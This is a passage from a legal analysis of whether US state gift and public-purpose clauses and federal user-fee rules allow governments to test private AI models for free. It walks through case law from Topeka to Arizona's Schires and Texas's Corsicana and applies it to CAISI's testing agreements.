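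Miller derived the limit from the nature of free government rather than from any clause of a constitution, and Justice Nathan Clifford dissented on that point. Nothing in the Kansas constitution forbade the bonds, Clifford wrote, and judges who struck down laws for offending an unwritten spirit would put themselves above both the constitution and the people. He also worried about the Cleveland lender, which had bought bonds that the legislature had expressly authorised and could not now collect on them. That objection still has force, although Libgober credits the public-purpose rule with making states more creditworthy and cites research that found higher bond prices in states that adopted it.

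### The retreat in Green v. Frazier

Forty-five years later the same court was far less strict. In 1919 North Dakota set up a state bank, a chain of state-owned flour mills and grain elevators, and a programme to build homes for residents, backed by up to $19 million in bonds. Taxpayers sued, arguing that taxing them for these businesses violated the Fourteenth Amendment by depriving them of property without due process of law. The state supreme court had already upheld the laws, finding that wheat farmers were losing $55 million a year, mostly because of the way private firms moved and marketed their grain.

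In *Green v. Frazier* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court also upheld the laws. Justice William Day reasoned that because legislators answer to voters, judges should make every presumption in a tax's favour and intervene only against a "clear and demonstrated usurpation of power". He declined to define a public purpose. North Dakota's people, legislature and highest court had all called these purposes public, and he thought local judges were better placed than federal ones to decide the question.

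Day distinguished *Topeka* without overruling it. Topeka had given money to a privately owned bridge factory, whereas North Dakota would own its bank and mills. The same distinction would help a state that tested AI models with its own staff and equipment. If the state instead paid a developer to test the developer's own models, the arrangement would look more like Topeka's. In practice, though, *Green* left nearly all such arguments to state judges and state constitutions.

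### Three families of clause

Some constitutional clauses explicitly require a public purpose. Illinois's constitution provides that public funds, property or credit "shall be used only for public purposes". Hawaii's forbids taxes, spending and the use of public credit "except for a public purpose", and North Carolina's limits the taxing power in similar terms. Judges applying these clauses look mainly at the aim of the spending.

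Other clauses ban gifts. New York may not give or lend its money "to or in aid of any private corporation". Colorado's constitution prohibits "any donation or grant to, or in aid of" a company. Neither clause mentions purpose, so a literal reading would ban even gifts that benefit the public. Most judges avoid that result. Some ask whether the government received something in return, which lawyers call consideration, because a purchase is not a gift. Others allow gifts that serve a public purpose.

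The remaining family bans lending the government's credit. New York's version is broader than its ban on gifts because it covers public corporations as well as private ones. The state may therefore give money to its own development agency but may not guarantee the agency's debts. The New York judges considered guarantees more dangerous because a gift happens once, while a guarantee can leave a later generation with debts it never agreed to.

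The exact wording of a clause could matter a good deal for a free safety test. When a state employee red-teams a model, the state lends no credit and pays no cash. The developer receives a service and a report, which a ban on gifts of "money" may not cover. Louisiana's clause covers "things of value" as well as funds, and a list of serious security flaws is surely a thing of value to the company whose model has them.

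### How state judges defer

William Maready, a taxpayer in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, challenged 24 deals in which his city and county had promised companies about $13.2 million to move there or expand. The governments reimbursed the companies for expenses such as site preparation, training and, in some cases, help relocating employees' spouses. Officials expected more than 5,500 jobs and planned to recover the money within seven years through property taxes. Maready won at trial but lost on appeal.

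In *Maready v. City of Winston-Salem* (1996), a majority of the Supreme Court of North Carolina applied a two-part test. The activity must have a reasonable connection with the community's needs, and it must benefit the public generally rather than particular interests. On the first part, the majority asked how closely the deals resembled activities the court had already approved, such as airports, public housing, and slum clearance in which a city sells the cleared land to developers. On the second, it cited jobs, a larger tax base and a more varied local economy.

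Although the companies received all the money, the judges called their gain "merely incidental" because it resulted from the governments' effort to serve residents. "Incidental" here describes the aim of the spending, not the size of the private gain. On that reasoning, a government test could save a developer millions of dollars without making the test illegal, as long as officials ran it to protect the public. In *Topeka*, the judges had used the same idea against the company, treating the town's benefit as the side effect.

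The North Carolina judges gave great weight to the legislature's statement that the deals served the public, but kept the final decision for themselves. They also took note of the legislature's sincerity. In 1968 the same court had struck down a law that financed private factories, partly because the legislators had passed a resolution calling their own law bad policy.

An older North Carolina case, from 1973, is closer to AI testing than *Maready* is. The court struck down tax-exempt bonds for companies' pollution controls. The law already required the companies to clean up, and the equipment would have been useful only to them, so the judges treated the public's benefit as incidental. The case suggests that a state would have trouble paying for tests that the law already required a developer to run. North Carolina's voters later amended the constitution to permit the bonds, and another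 amendment allowed the state to pay private parties directly for public purposes.

Justice Robert Orr's dissent in *Maready* cited the county's own numbers, which showed that the promised jobs amounted to less than 4% of local employment, that an estimated 85% of them went to people who already lived in the county, and that unemployment had been between 2.5% and 5% in the months on record. If that was enough to show a public purpose, he wrote, little remained of the constitutional limit.

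North Carolina courts would probably accept public spending on safety testing more readily than they accepted business incentives. According to the UNC School of Government's *A Look at North Carolina’s Constitutional Public Purpose Requirement*, judges there routinely uphold spending on traditional services such as fire protection and public health. Mulligan writes in *When May NC Local Governments Pay an Economic Development Incentive?* that incentives get far more scrutiny than ordinary public activities. Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons looks much more like a public health service than a grant to a factory.

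New York's judges deferred even more. Fifty taxpayers challenged grants in the state's 2008–09 budget. Most of the grants were for semiconductor plants and other business projects, and some were for promoting the state's apples and wine. To win, the taxpayers had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the spending was unconstitutional. The New York Court of Appeals dismissed the case by five votes to two before they could gather any evidence.

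The court upheld the business grants because the state had sent the money through its development corporation. The constitution allows gifts to public corporations, and the majority held that once the corporation had the money, it no longer belonged to the state. The farm promotion money went straight from the state to private associations, so the judges had to consider its purpose. They applied the standard from a 1971 case about a publicly financed football stadium under private management, which allows spending if its main purpose is public and the private benefit is incidental. They held that promoting a major industry met that standard.

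Judge Eugene Pigott wrote in dissent that the majority's interpretation left the constitution's gift clause with no effect. He quoted a 1921 decision noting that New York had banned the old gifts of credit to railways even though they had also served an important public purpose. Judge Robert Smith calculated that one $300 million grant, which would create 450 jobs and save 250, would cost more than $400,000 per job. Because the case ended so early, no court heard evidence on whether the grants were worth the money.

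### Why Colorado gave up on a literal ban

Colorado's judges tried to enforce their constitution as written. In 1879 they struck down Boulder County's donation of 2,000 shares to a railway. They reasoned that any donor can claim some public benefit, so a public-benefit exception would make the ban on such donations worthless. In the 1890s they struck down a law to buy seed and grain for farmers who had lost their crops to drought. There they relied on a separate clause, which forbids appropriations for charitable, industrial, educational or benevolent purposes to anyone "not under the absolute control of the state".

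The court abandoned this approach in a case about pensions. In 1940 the state auditor refused to pay two retired judges because retired people are no longer under the state's control. The court saw that the literal rule would also end the pensions of many other public employees and make recruitment harder. It decided that a payment with a present public purpose was lawful even if the recipient benefited personally.

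Payne's *Does the Colorado Constitution Prohibit Benevolent Legislation?*, an article on the blog of the state legislature's lawyers, applies a literal reading of the clause to a law against murder. Such a law has a benevolent purpose, costs money to enforce and benefits people the state does not control, namely those who would otherwise be killed. Read literally, the clause could prohibit almost any appropriation, including funding for food inspection or for testing AI models.

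By 1991 Colorado was offering up to $115 million in incentives, mainly to attract a United Airlines maintenance base. The governor asked the Supreme Court of Colorado whether the legislation was constitutional, and in *In Re Interrogatory Propounded by Governor Roy Romer on House Bill 91S-1005* (1991) the majority held that it was constitutional on its face. The majority's standard for appropriations sounds stricter than New York's. Judges do not presume a public purpose just because the legislature passed a law. The purpose must be "discrete and particularized" and must outweigh the private interests that the law incidentally serves.

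Payne doubts that the line between the two cases makes sense, because the farmers' seed would have produced jobs too, along with food. *Limits of Constitutional Language* (2002), a study of Colorado's 1876 convention, is harsher. It concludes that sustained pressure from the legislature and acquiescence by the judges destroyed the delegates' substantive limits, and that only their procedural rules for passing laws held up.

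### Why Congress faces almost no test

The federal Constitution has no gift clause. It lets Congress tax and spend for the "general Welfare of the United States", and that phrase is the closest thing to a federal public-purpose test. James Madison thought the phrase referred only to the other powers the Constitution lists, while Alexander Hamilton thought it gave Congress a separate power to spend for any national good.

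The U.S. Supreme Court adopted Hamilton's view in *United States v. Butler* (1936), but struck down the scheme in that case, which taxed food and cotton processors to pay farmers to grow less. The judges thought it regulated farming, which belonged to the states. In *Helvering v. Davis* (1937), they upheld Social Security pensions. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that Congress decides what serves the general welfare, unless its choice is "clearly wrong, a display of arbitrary power". In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the court noted that it had questioned whether judges could enforce the general-welfare limit at all. NIST's budget request gives "marketplace dominance" as one aim of CAISI's work, and even that aim would almost certainly pass this test.

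Few people could bring the question to federal court, where plaintiffs must have suffered a concrete injury of their own, a requirement called standing. In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court turned away a taxpayer who objected to federal grants for the health of mothers and babies, because she shared her interest in the treasury with millions of others and her own part of it was too small to measure. The main exception, from *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), covers challenges to spending by Congress under the ban on establishing religion, and the court has kept it narrow. In 2006 the court applied the reasoning from *Frothingham* to Ohio taxpayers who objected to tax breaks for a Jeep factory. They had sued in state court, but the defendants had moved the case to federal court. State courts often allow taxpayer suits more readily, which is how Maready and the fifty New Yorkers got a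 hearing.

A private testing firm that lost customers to CAISI's free service might have standing to sue, because lost business is a concrete injury. It would still have to show that CAISI had broken some law. The general welfare clause would help it little, so it would have to rely on statutes, such as those on how agencies may use their appropriations and when they must charge for services.

### Does deference leave any limit?

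Libgober's survey is the best evidence that little is left of the public-purpose test. He searched for state cases reported between August 1994 and August 2014 that used the phrase "public purpose", and found 173 that concerned the test. None struck down an economic incentive on public-purpose grounds. Taxpayers seem to have responded by suing less. Courts reported about twenty or more such cases a year in the 1970s, and he expected about two a year after his survey. His search would have missed some gift-clause cases that judges decided without using the phrase, and Arizona's supreme court struck down an incentive in 2021. Even so, the test is unlikely to make officials careful, because it almost never changes the result of a case.

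The usual defence of judicial deference is that elected bodies should judge public benefit. Legislators can gather evidence, compare uses of money, and be voted out if they choose badly. Judges' mistakes are harder to correct. North Carolina had to amend its constitution to undo two rulings. Views on what governments should fund also change, and Miller's appeal to custom would have made it hard for a government to take on any new task, including testing AI models.

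The defence has a weak point, because judges have sometimes deferred to legislatures on questions that voters had answered differently. New Yorkers rejected an amendment in 1967 that would have allowed grants and loans to companies for economic development. North Carolinians rejected a related one in 1993, although the *Maready* majority reasonably replied that this amendment concerned borrowing without a vote. Competition between states also distorts the judgement of elected bodies and judges. In 1980 West Virginia's chief justice called a business subsidy bad policy and obviously contrary to the rule, but upheld it because judges elsewhere were upholding theirs. That pressure would be weaker for AI safety tests, because states do not need to outbid each other for them.

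Deference to elected officials also assumes that voters can find out what their money bought. Winston-Salem's officials negotiated in private but had to approve each contract at a public meeting, and voters could compare the promised jobs with the real ones. When a safety test's results stay with the government and the developer, voters cannot make a similar comparison, so the case for deference is weaker.

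Libgober wants judges to look at how officials made a deal and require the care and competence that government agencies normally bring to similar transactions. He argues that judges have borrowed too much from contract law. In contract cases, courts rarely ask whether a price was fair, on the assumption that people look after their own money, but officials are spending someone else's. For a testing programme, his approach might mean asking whether officials had checked what testing the developer would do by itself before they did the work for free.

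Arizona, Texas and New Mexico are the main examples of states that still enforce their clauses strictly, and they look particularly closely at what the government gets in return. Washington's supreme court held in 1974 that public loans to companies for pollution controls were unlawful whether or not they served a public purpose.

Some courts ask only what the public gets in return for its spending, while strict courts also ask whether the return is worth what the public pays. Louisiana's judges took the less strict approach in 2006, when they considered a plan by the small city of Gonzales to issue up to $42 million in bonds for a Cabela's sporting-goods store, repay them from sales taxes and lease the building to the company. They upheld the plan as an exchange because the city expected more tax revenue and the company had taken on obligations.

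## Would a test of a private AI model pass the strictest state rules?

Arizona's supreme court would probably have struck down the Gonzales store deal, because it gives no weight to tax revenue that a city only hopes to collect. Texas and New Mexico also enforce their gift clauses, each under its own rule. A state-funded safety test would probably be lawful in all three states if the state owned the findings and published them. If only the developer saw the findings, the test would probably be unlawful in Arizona and New Mexico and at risk in Texas. The leading cases concern parking spaces, a branch campus, swimming lanes and union leave, so applying them to AI requires analogy.

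### Arizona compares the price with the return

Arizona's constitution bars the state and its cities from making "any donation or grant, by subsidy or otherwise" to a private party. Judges there first ask whether the spending serves a public purpose, and they defer to elected officials on that question about as much as North Carolina's judges do. Spending can pass this test even if a company gains more than the public. The judges then compare what the government paid with what it received, and they treat a payment grossly out of proportion to the return as an unlawful gift.

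Phoenix faced this comparison after it promised up to $97.4 million to the builder of CityNorth, a planned district of shops, offices and hotels. In return, the builder would keep 2,980 garage spaces open to the public for 45 years and reserve another 200 for commuters. That is up to about $30,600 a space, and CityNorth's own customers could fill all but the 200. The city argued that the project would also bring in sales tax.

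In *Turken v. Gordon* (2010), Justice Hurwitz wrote that judges should count only what the other party has promised to provide, at its fair market value. The builder in Phoenix's deal had not promised any tax revenue. Hurwitz gave the example of a city that must repair a sewer to stop a deadly disease from spreading, where several contractors would do the job for $5,000. On Phoenix's reasoning, the city could pay one of them $5 million because the lives saved would be worth more. The court thought Phoenix's deal very probably unconstitutional but let it stand because earlier rulings had confused cities about what counted.

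The sewer example fits AI testing closely. A state that paid $2 million for a test worth $200,000 could not defend the price by pointing to the epidemic the test might prevent.

The city of Peoria, near Phoenix, got no such reprieve. It agreed to pay Huntington University, a private school based in Indiana, up to $1,875,000 to open a digital-media campus, and the campus's landlord up to $737,596 for renovations. The city's expert put the economic impact at $11.3 million, more than four times the total payment. Writing for a unanimous court in *Schires v. Carlat* (2021), Justice Timmer gave no value to that impact or to the $206,630 the city expected in taxes. The university and the landlord had promised only to run their own businesses, and she saw no difference between paying them to do that and paying a hamburger chain to open a branch.

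Timmer also thought it irrelevant that the campus would never have opened without the money. An economist would ask about this effect, called additionality, first, but it plays no part in Arizona's comparison. Since her ruling, Arizona judges no longer defer to officials on what a return is worth, because they consider that a question of fact rather than policy.

### Texas looks for public control

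The Texas constitution has several gift clauses, and the one judges cite most bars local governments from granting "public money or thing of value in aid of, or to" any private party. The modern test comes from *Texas Mun. League Intergovernmental Risk Pool v. Texas Workers' Comp. Comm'n* (2002), in which the Supreme Court of Texas found that payments required under the state's workers' compensation law were not gifts. Justice Young restated the test in *Borgelt v. Austin Firefighters Association* (2024). The spending must bring a public benefit, its predominant objective must be a legitimate public purpose, and the government must keep enough control over the money to ensure that the purpose is achieved.

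Texas is more lenient than Arizona about price, because the return must be sufficient but need not equal the payment. It is stricter about motive, because the main purpose of the deal must be public. An Arizona city may enter a deal that mainly benefits a company, as long as the price is fair.

*JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. v. City of Corsicana and Navarro County*, decided on 8 May 2026, shows how far the two states have diverged. The city and county had pledged part of their sales tax to pay off the construction loan for a Gander Mountain outdoor store, which was meant to attract other shops. The store closed after eleven years, and both governments stopped paying, arguing that the public purpose had ended. Chief Justice Blacklock disagreed, because the shopping centre had apparently gone on producing trade and tax revenue, and he counted both as a return to the public. He sent the case back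 to the trial court because the record was incomplete. Arizona would not have counted the trade or the tax revenue.

Blacklock also identified the features that probably gave the public enough control. Payments began only after the store opened, the money went into an account that could be used only to repay the loan, and each payment rose and fell with sales. A state could copy all three when it pays for testing. The ruling is also reassuring about models that developers retire within months of a test, since a properly designed payment does not become unlawful because the product is gone.

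The most useful case for AI safety is an older one that Blacklock recounts, *Barrington v. Cokinos* (1960). The city of Beaumont provided land for a rerouted railway line, although it could have made the railroads pay. The Texas court held that this was not a donation, because the new route removed sixteen street-level railway crossings. By the same reasoning, a state could pay for safety testing even if it could have ordered the developer to pay. North Carolina's judges reached the opposite conclusion in 1973, when they rejected bonds for pollution controls that companies already had to install.

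### New Mexico bans donations for good causes too

New Mexico's constitution forbids the state from making any donation, "directly or indirectly", to or in aid of any person, association or "public or private corporation". Because the ban covers public corporations, the state cannot make the donation through a state development agency, as New York's judges allowed there.

In *Village of Deming v. Hosdreg Co.* (1956), New Mexico's supreme court defined a donation as a transfer of something of value without consideration. A year later, in *State ex rel. Mechem v. Hannah*, it struck down state aid to ranchers who needed livestock feed in a drought, reasoning that the constitution bans donations for good causes as well as doubtful ones. Colorado's judges had once taken the same view of aid to drought-stricken farmers but later abandoned it. New Mexico instead added exceptions to its constitution.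 One of them allows the state to support job creation by providing land, buildings or infrastructure, but a safety test is none of these.

A New Mexico programme that gave the test away would therefore be unlawful even if it protected people from a dangerous model. The state would have to show that it had bought something. It is less clear how closely New Mexico's judges would examine the price.

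### When the money goes to the tester

Most gift cases involve a government paying a company. In AI testing, the government pays the testers, and the developer receives their work but no public money. Suppose a state pays a university laboratory $2 million to red-team a private company's model. Officials might argue that the developer has received no gift, because the money went to the laboratory, which earned it.

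Arizona's judges have twice rejected much the same argument. Scottsdale let a swimming club use lanes in its public pools at low hourly rates, although a rival offered $284,640 a year more. The city argued that it had spent nothing, so there was nothing to compare. In *Neptune Swimming Foundation v. City of Scottsdale*, Justice Timmer (2024) replied that the ban covers the exclusive use of public property as well as money. The city still won on this point because the club ran a youth programme for it in return, and non-monetary benefits can count.

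The other case is closer to publicly funded AI testing. Phoenix paid some of its employees to work for their union instead of the city. Four did so full time, others shared 3,183 hours a year, and the arrangement cost about $499,000 a year. Justice Bolick (2024), in *Mark Gilmore v. Kate Gallego*, called it an impermissible subsidy. The city did not supervise the employees or receive reports on their work, and the union had promised almost nothing in exchange. A state that paid testers but let the developer direct them would be in the same position as Phoenix.

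The Texas court had upheld a very similar arrangement a month earlier. Austin gave its firefighters 5,600 hours of paid leave a year for association business. The association received no cash, but Young treated the leave as something the clause could cover. The contract was lawful because it limited the leave to activities that helped the fire department and required the fire chief to approve each request. Young warned that a lawful contract would not protect the city if people ignored its limits in practice. Justice Busby, dissenting in part in *Borgelt v. Austin Firefighters Association*, thought people were already ignoring them. He and two colleagues saw the clauses as protection against a government that special interests can capture, and he accused the city of a "head-in-the-sand approach" to how firefighters used the time. A testing programme in Texas would have to satisfy both judges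 like Young and judges like Busby.

In a footnote in *Turken*, Hurwitz wrote that Arizona's comparison does not apply to help given without a contract, such as aid to the needy, because the recipient promises nothing in return. A state could argue that its free test is a public service of that kind, and that otherwise a fire inspector who tells a shopkeeper about faulty wiring has made an unlawful gift. The inspector is a strong example because he chooses what to inspect and works for the public. The argument is much weaker when the developer requests the test, chooses the product, and nobody else may read the report. After the Phoenix ruling, Arizona's judges seem unlikely to let a large company rely on an exception they described with the poor in mind.

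### One laboratory, four arrangements

The $2 million could buy quite different things. The table gives the likeliest result in each state.

| What the state does with the $2 million | Arizona | Texas | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report: the state owns and publishes the findings | Lawful at a fair price | Lawful | Lawful |
| Private report: only the developer sees the findings | Unlawful | Doubtful | Unlawful |
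| Audit vouchers: start-ups choose an auditor and the state pays | Unlawful without a return of similar value | Lawful with a statute and controls | Unlawful |
| Purchase check: the state tests a model it is about to buy | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

With a public report, the state buys the laboratory's work and keeps the result. An Arizona judge would mainly ask whether the work is worth $2 million. The Institute for Progress allows roughly $350,000 a year for one technical employee, so the money would pay for nearly six people for a year. A state could compare that with the laboratory's timesheets. Competing bids would also help show that the price is fair. Hurwitz thought that the danger of a hidden subsidy grows when a government invites no other offers, and in the Scottsdale case Timmer accepted a losing bid as evidence of market value. The state would not have to choose the cheapest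 laboratory, because Arizona's judges ask only whether the deal was roughly fair.

The developer would still benefit from a public report without paying for it, but a 1971 Arizona case suggests that this would not matter. The town of Gila Bend built a water line that served a single factory, and the judges upheld the spending because the town kept ownership and control of the line. A state-owned report on one company's model is similar. Unlike Phoenix's parking spaces, which lost value to the public whenever a shopper took one, a finding about a flaw remains useful to the state and everyone else after the developer has read it.

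If the report is private, the state pays for the test and only the developer learns the results. The public might get a safer model, but the developer has not promised one. In Arizona that is an indirect benefit, like Peoria's $11.3 million, and has no value in the comparison between what the state pays and what it receives. New Mexico's judges would probably see the test as a valuable service given for nothing.

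The same arrangement would have a better chance in Texas, where *Barrington* supports safety spending and judges presume that officials act for the public. It could still fail for lack of control, because the state could choose the laboratory and restrict what the money buys but could not find out whether the developer fixed anything. Young observed how easy it is to decorate an unlawful transfer with "a mere bauble of public purpose", and a safety programme whose results the state never sees would be open to that criticism.

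Whether audit vouchers pass would depend on the state. In Arizona, a start-up that agrees to have its own product audited is promising to improve its own business, as Peoria's landlord did. Even proof that the start-up could not have afforded an audit would not save the voucher. Texas voters amended their constitution in 1987 to make economic development a public purpose, so the legislature could set up a voucher scheme for young companies. Blacklock held that the other requirements still apply to such grants. A voucher that the state pays directly to the auditor, only after the audit is complete, would probably meet them.

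In *Utah Technology Finance Corp. v. Wilkinson* (1986), Utah's highest court largely upheld a state-created corporation that financed small technology companies, and accepted that helping them could serve the public. Utah's clause bars the state from lending its credit to private enterprises or buying their shares, but it does not mention gifts, so vouchers would be easier to defend there than in Arizona. The ban on buying shares would also stop the state from taking a small stake in each start-up to give taxpayers a return. Arizona's clause contains a similar ban.

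The purchase check is the safest arrangement because the state itself needs the results. Before it puts a model on employees' computers, it has to know whether the model will leak residents' tax records or obey instructions hidden in an email. The developer may learn a great deal from the same test, but in all three states the government receives something it can use directly.

Judges might still decide that a test the state calls part of a purchase is a gift to the developer. Bolick wrote that officials cannot shield a gift from scrutiny by putting it inside a larger contract. If a state spent $2 million testing a model for which it planned to pay $50,000 a year, and gave the full report to the developer, a taxpayer could plausibly argue that the purchase was a pretext for a gift. Young acknowledged that Texas has not settled how closely judges should examine one part of a larger contract.

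### The contract terms that decide the result

Ownership of the findings matters most in Arizona and New Mexico, because it means the state gets something for its money. A state that owned the report could share it with the developer and still say it had bought something. The developer could also pay the state for its copy, which would leave little that could be called a gift.

Publishing the report probably matters less to a judge than to the public. A state that owned a report and kept it secret would still have received something of value under Arizona's test. But publication would make the benefit to residents much easier to prove, and in Texas it would be good evidence that the public purpose came first. The contract could let the state withhold attack instructions permanently and the rest for a fixed period, to give the developer time to make repairs.

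A right to retest is the contract term that would most help a private report meet the public-purpose test in Texas. The state could check each repaired version and stop paying if the developer did nothing, which is the kind of control Blacklock looked for in Corsicana. The right would also help in Arizona, because the developer provides access to an unreleased model under the contract, and a judge could put a price on that access.

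A duty to fix flaws may be the strongest term in Texas, but its value in Arizona is uncertain. Timmer gave no credit for the landlord's promise to renovate his own building, and a developer that repairs its own model is arguably doing the same. However, Arizona's judges once counted a private hospital's promise to keep working with the state's medical school, although that promise brought in no money. A duty to fix flaws resembles the hospital's promise more than the landlord's because it protects strangers, but a careful state would not rely on it alone.

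The contract must state precisely what the developer promises. Huntington University had also agreed to take part in "economic development activities" with Peoria, but the contract did not specify the number or length of the meetings. Timmer wrote that the city could not escape scrutiny by leaving out the details a judge would need to value the promise. For the same reason, a clause in which a developer agrees to "cooperate on safety" would be worth nothing, but a judge could value a promise of 90 days' access to each new version with a stated amount of free computing. Developers already make offers of roughly this kind, as Anthropic did to the federal government in 2026.

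In Arizona, a promise to do what the law already requires does not count as a return for public spending. Bolick gave the union no credit for representing workers in grievance hearings, because it already had a legal duty to do so. Under this rule, if a state requires developers to test their models and repair serious flaws, a developer cannot offer those things in exchange for a free test. Stricter safety laws therefore make it harder for the state to justify paying for the work, unless it asks the developer for something more.

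Arizona officials should also expect a lawsuit. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, supplied lawyers for the challengers in the Peoria, Scottsdale and union cases. Challengers must prove that the payment was out of proportion. The Peoria residents did so largely because the city's only evidence of value was its economic forecast, and the court also awarded them their lawyers' fees. Arizona would be much better prepared than Peoria was if it got two or three quotes for the testing and kept the report.

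## Must the US government charge the developer for a test?

The government probably does not have to charge the developer in most cases, although charging is the legal default. No gift clause binds Congress, but Congress expects federal agencies to charge people who receive special services from them, and it gave NIST its own rule to that effect. CAISI is part of NIST, so its free tests are open to challenge if a test counts as a service to the developer and nobody has properly waived the charge.

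### A duty that officials can waive

Under section 275a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce "shall charge" for services that NIST performs under section 273, unless the Secretary determines that "the interest of the Government would be best served by waiving the charge". The price may be fixed in advance or based on the cost of the work.

Section 275c adds a minimum price for calibration (checking a customer's instrument against a national standard), reference materials and "other comparable services". Red-teaming a chatbot has little in common with calibrating a thermometer, so this section probably doesn't apply to CAISI.

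NIST's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies, Services, Procedures, and Fees*, require a fee for all measurement services unless the director, or someone the director picks, waives it in the interest of the government. An official well below the Secretary of Commerce can therefore make a test free. The rules date from 1980 and were written for physical instruments. They set a minimum fee of $10, require customers to pay for shipping, and describe the time signals that NIST broadcasts by radio.

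No developer appears to have paid for a CAISI test, and no public source shows an official formally waiving a charge. NIST announced the May 2026 agreements as work "in the public interest" that would also drive "voluntary product improvements". The White House's testing framework might settle the matter, but the administration had not released it in September 2026, a month after finishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials may have waived the charge without announcing it, or they may think no charge was ever due. The second seems more likely, since NIST presents the tests as collaboration and not as something it sells.

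### Whose test is it?

All of section 275a depends on section 273, which lists the parties NIST may work for. In the U.S. Code's *Functions; for whom exercised* (2024), these include the US government, international organisations, friendly governments, American states, and any firm or individual, in the United States or a friendly country, whose work requires "the use of standards or standard measuring instruments".

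A critic of free testing could make a good case that CAISI is working for the developer. The developer hands over a product, NIST staff measure it, and the developer gets a confidential report, much as an ordinary calibration customer does. In section 272 of the U.S. Code, Congress also gave NIST the job of helping industry to ensure "product reliability" and to develop measurement methods. If a small instrument maker has to pay for a calibration, it is hard to see why OpenAI should get weeks of adversarial testing by experts for free.

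The government's best reply is that CAISI is working for the government. Under NIST's rules, Congress provides most of the money for research that meets "broad general needs", while a company pays for work on its own specialised problem. CAISI looks for the same few dangers in every leading model and passes what it finds to the security agencies, and Congress funds it to do so. The developer supplies the model but doesn't order the test. Section 273 lists the government itself as a possible customer, so a test that the NSA wants is a service to the NSA, and any bill under section 275a would go to the NSA.

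The government's reading fits most of CAISI's work better, but it fits badly where the developer proposed the test and the main result was a fix to its product. The July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent falls between these cases because OpenAI and CAISI carried it out together.

NIST has other reasons to avoid calling developers customers. Its rules bar customers from using test results to imply that NIST approves a product, and from citing NIST in advertising meant to make people buy. Anthropic came close to breaking these rules when it cited CAISI's praise in the notice that Fable 5 was back on sale. NIST also says it generally does not offer measurement services that customers can get from commercial laboratories, and OpenAI already uses outside firms for biological and cyber testing. If CAISI's evaluations were ordinary measurement services, NIST would have to explain why it offers some of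 them.

A separate NIST programme looks much more like a service for customers. In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which NIST scheduled to begin testing in summer 2026, developers volunteer their models and NIST scores them on data that the models cannot have seen in training. According to NIST, developers can learn how their own models and their rivals' models perform on the same data without organising an evaluation themselves. NIST's description does not mention a fee. But NIST publishes the scores, so it can argue that each developer's result is one entry in a public comparison.

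### The general rule on user fees

NIST's statute is one case of a wider policy. Congress declared in the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, now section 9701 of Title 31, that a service an agency provides to a particular person should pay for itself as far as possible. The act lets agency heads set fees by regulation. The fees must be fair and based on the government's costs, the value to the recipient, the public interest served and other relevant facts.

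Congress wrote "may" in the 1952 Act and "shall" in NIST's law, so an agency that charges nothing doesn't break the 1952 Act. Congress has since added many narrower fee laws, some of which fix the exact amount. Agencies now collect more than $500 billion a year through hundreds of fees, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2023), a federal body that studies how agencies work.

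The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, turned the permission into an instruction. Its *Circular No. A-25 Revised* (1993) directs agencies to charge every identifiable recipient of a "special benefit", meaning a benefit beyond what the general public receives. The 1993 version is the one in *Circulars*, OMB's list of standing instructions, and the Department of Energy relied on it in February 2026 when it proposed changes to its own pricing rules.

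OMB gives three examples of a special benefit, and a confidential safety test resembles all of them.

- The service gives the recipient a more immediate or substantial gain than the public gets, as a patent does. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a day because CAISI had told it where the flaws were.
- The service "contributes to public confidence" in the recipient's business, as federal deposit insurance does for a bank. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite government testing as a reason to trust their products.
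- The agency performs the service at the recipient's request or for its convenience, and it goes beyond what others in the industry regularly receive. This example fits least well, because CAISI offers much the same tests to all the leading American developers.

OMB tells agencies to recover the full cost, including costs to other parts of the government. If four CAISI employees spent six weeks on a test, their time would cost about $160,000, at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year per technical employee. A demanding set of cyber tasks could use up to $195,000 in tokens. Together, these costs could reach about $355,000, less than 0.2% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training Gemini. CAISI would then add a share of the cost of management, the research behind the test, and any time spent by NSA or Energy Department specialists. A fee of around that size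 would hardly deter a frontier developer, though it might well deter a start-up.

When the government acts like a business rather than as a sovereign, OMB prefers that it charge the market price. One of OMB's aims is to let private firms compete with the government "without disadvantage". A free CAISI test fails that aim wherever a private tester could have sold the same work.

OMB also says that an agency should charge nothing for a service when the beneficiary is hard to identify and the service mainly helps the general public. But when the public gains only as a "necessary consequence" of the help to one recipient, OMB says that recipient should pay the whole cost.

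An agency must ask OMB for an exception, which lasts at most four years unless OMB renews it. But a statute that deals with a fee takes precedence over OMB's rules. Section 275a lets the Secretary of Commerce waive NIST's charges, so the Secretary probably does not need OMB's approval for a waiver. OMB still expects each agency to review its programmes every two years and consider whether to charge for them. The first testing agreements date from August 2024, so the Commerce Department should have done this for CAISI at least once.

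### How judges separate private benefit from public benefit

The Supreme Court interpreted the 1952 Act in two cases it decided on the same day in 1974. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, cable companies challenged an annual fee of 30 cents per subscriber, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set to recover everything it spent on regulating cable television.

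Justice William Douglas read the Act narrowly because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and he doubted that Congress had meant to hand that power to an agency. He described a fee as a charge for a voluntary act, such as applying for a licence, that brings the applicant a benefit other people don't get. He reasoned that some of the FCC's work must have benefited the public, unless the whole scheme of regulation was a failure. The FCC could not charge the companies for that part, and the Court sent the fee back for the agency to recalculate.

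In *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Co.*, the commission had billed electricity and gas companies each year in proportion to their business, including some that had no case before it that year. The Court ruled that the Act allows a charge for a specific service to a specific company, but not for merely belonging to a regulated industry. It relied on an earlier version of OMB's circular, including the rule against charging when the beneficiary is hard to identify.

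This ruling means the Commerce Department could not use the 1952 Act to bill OpenAI, Google and xAI annually for CAISI's general running costs. Congress would have to authorise such a levy, as it later did for the power commission's successor.

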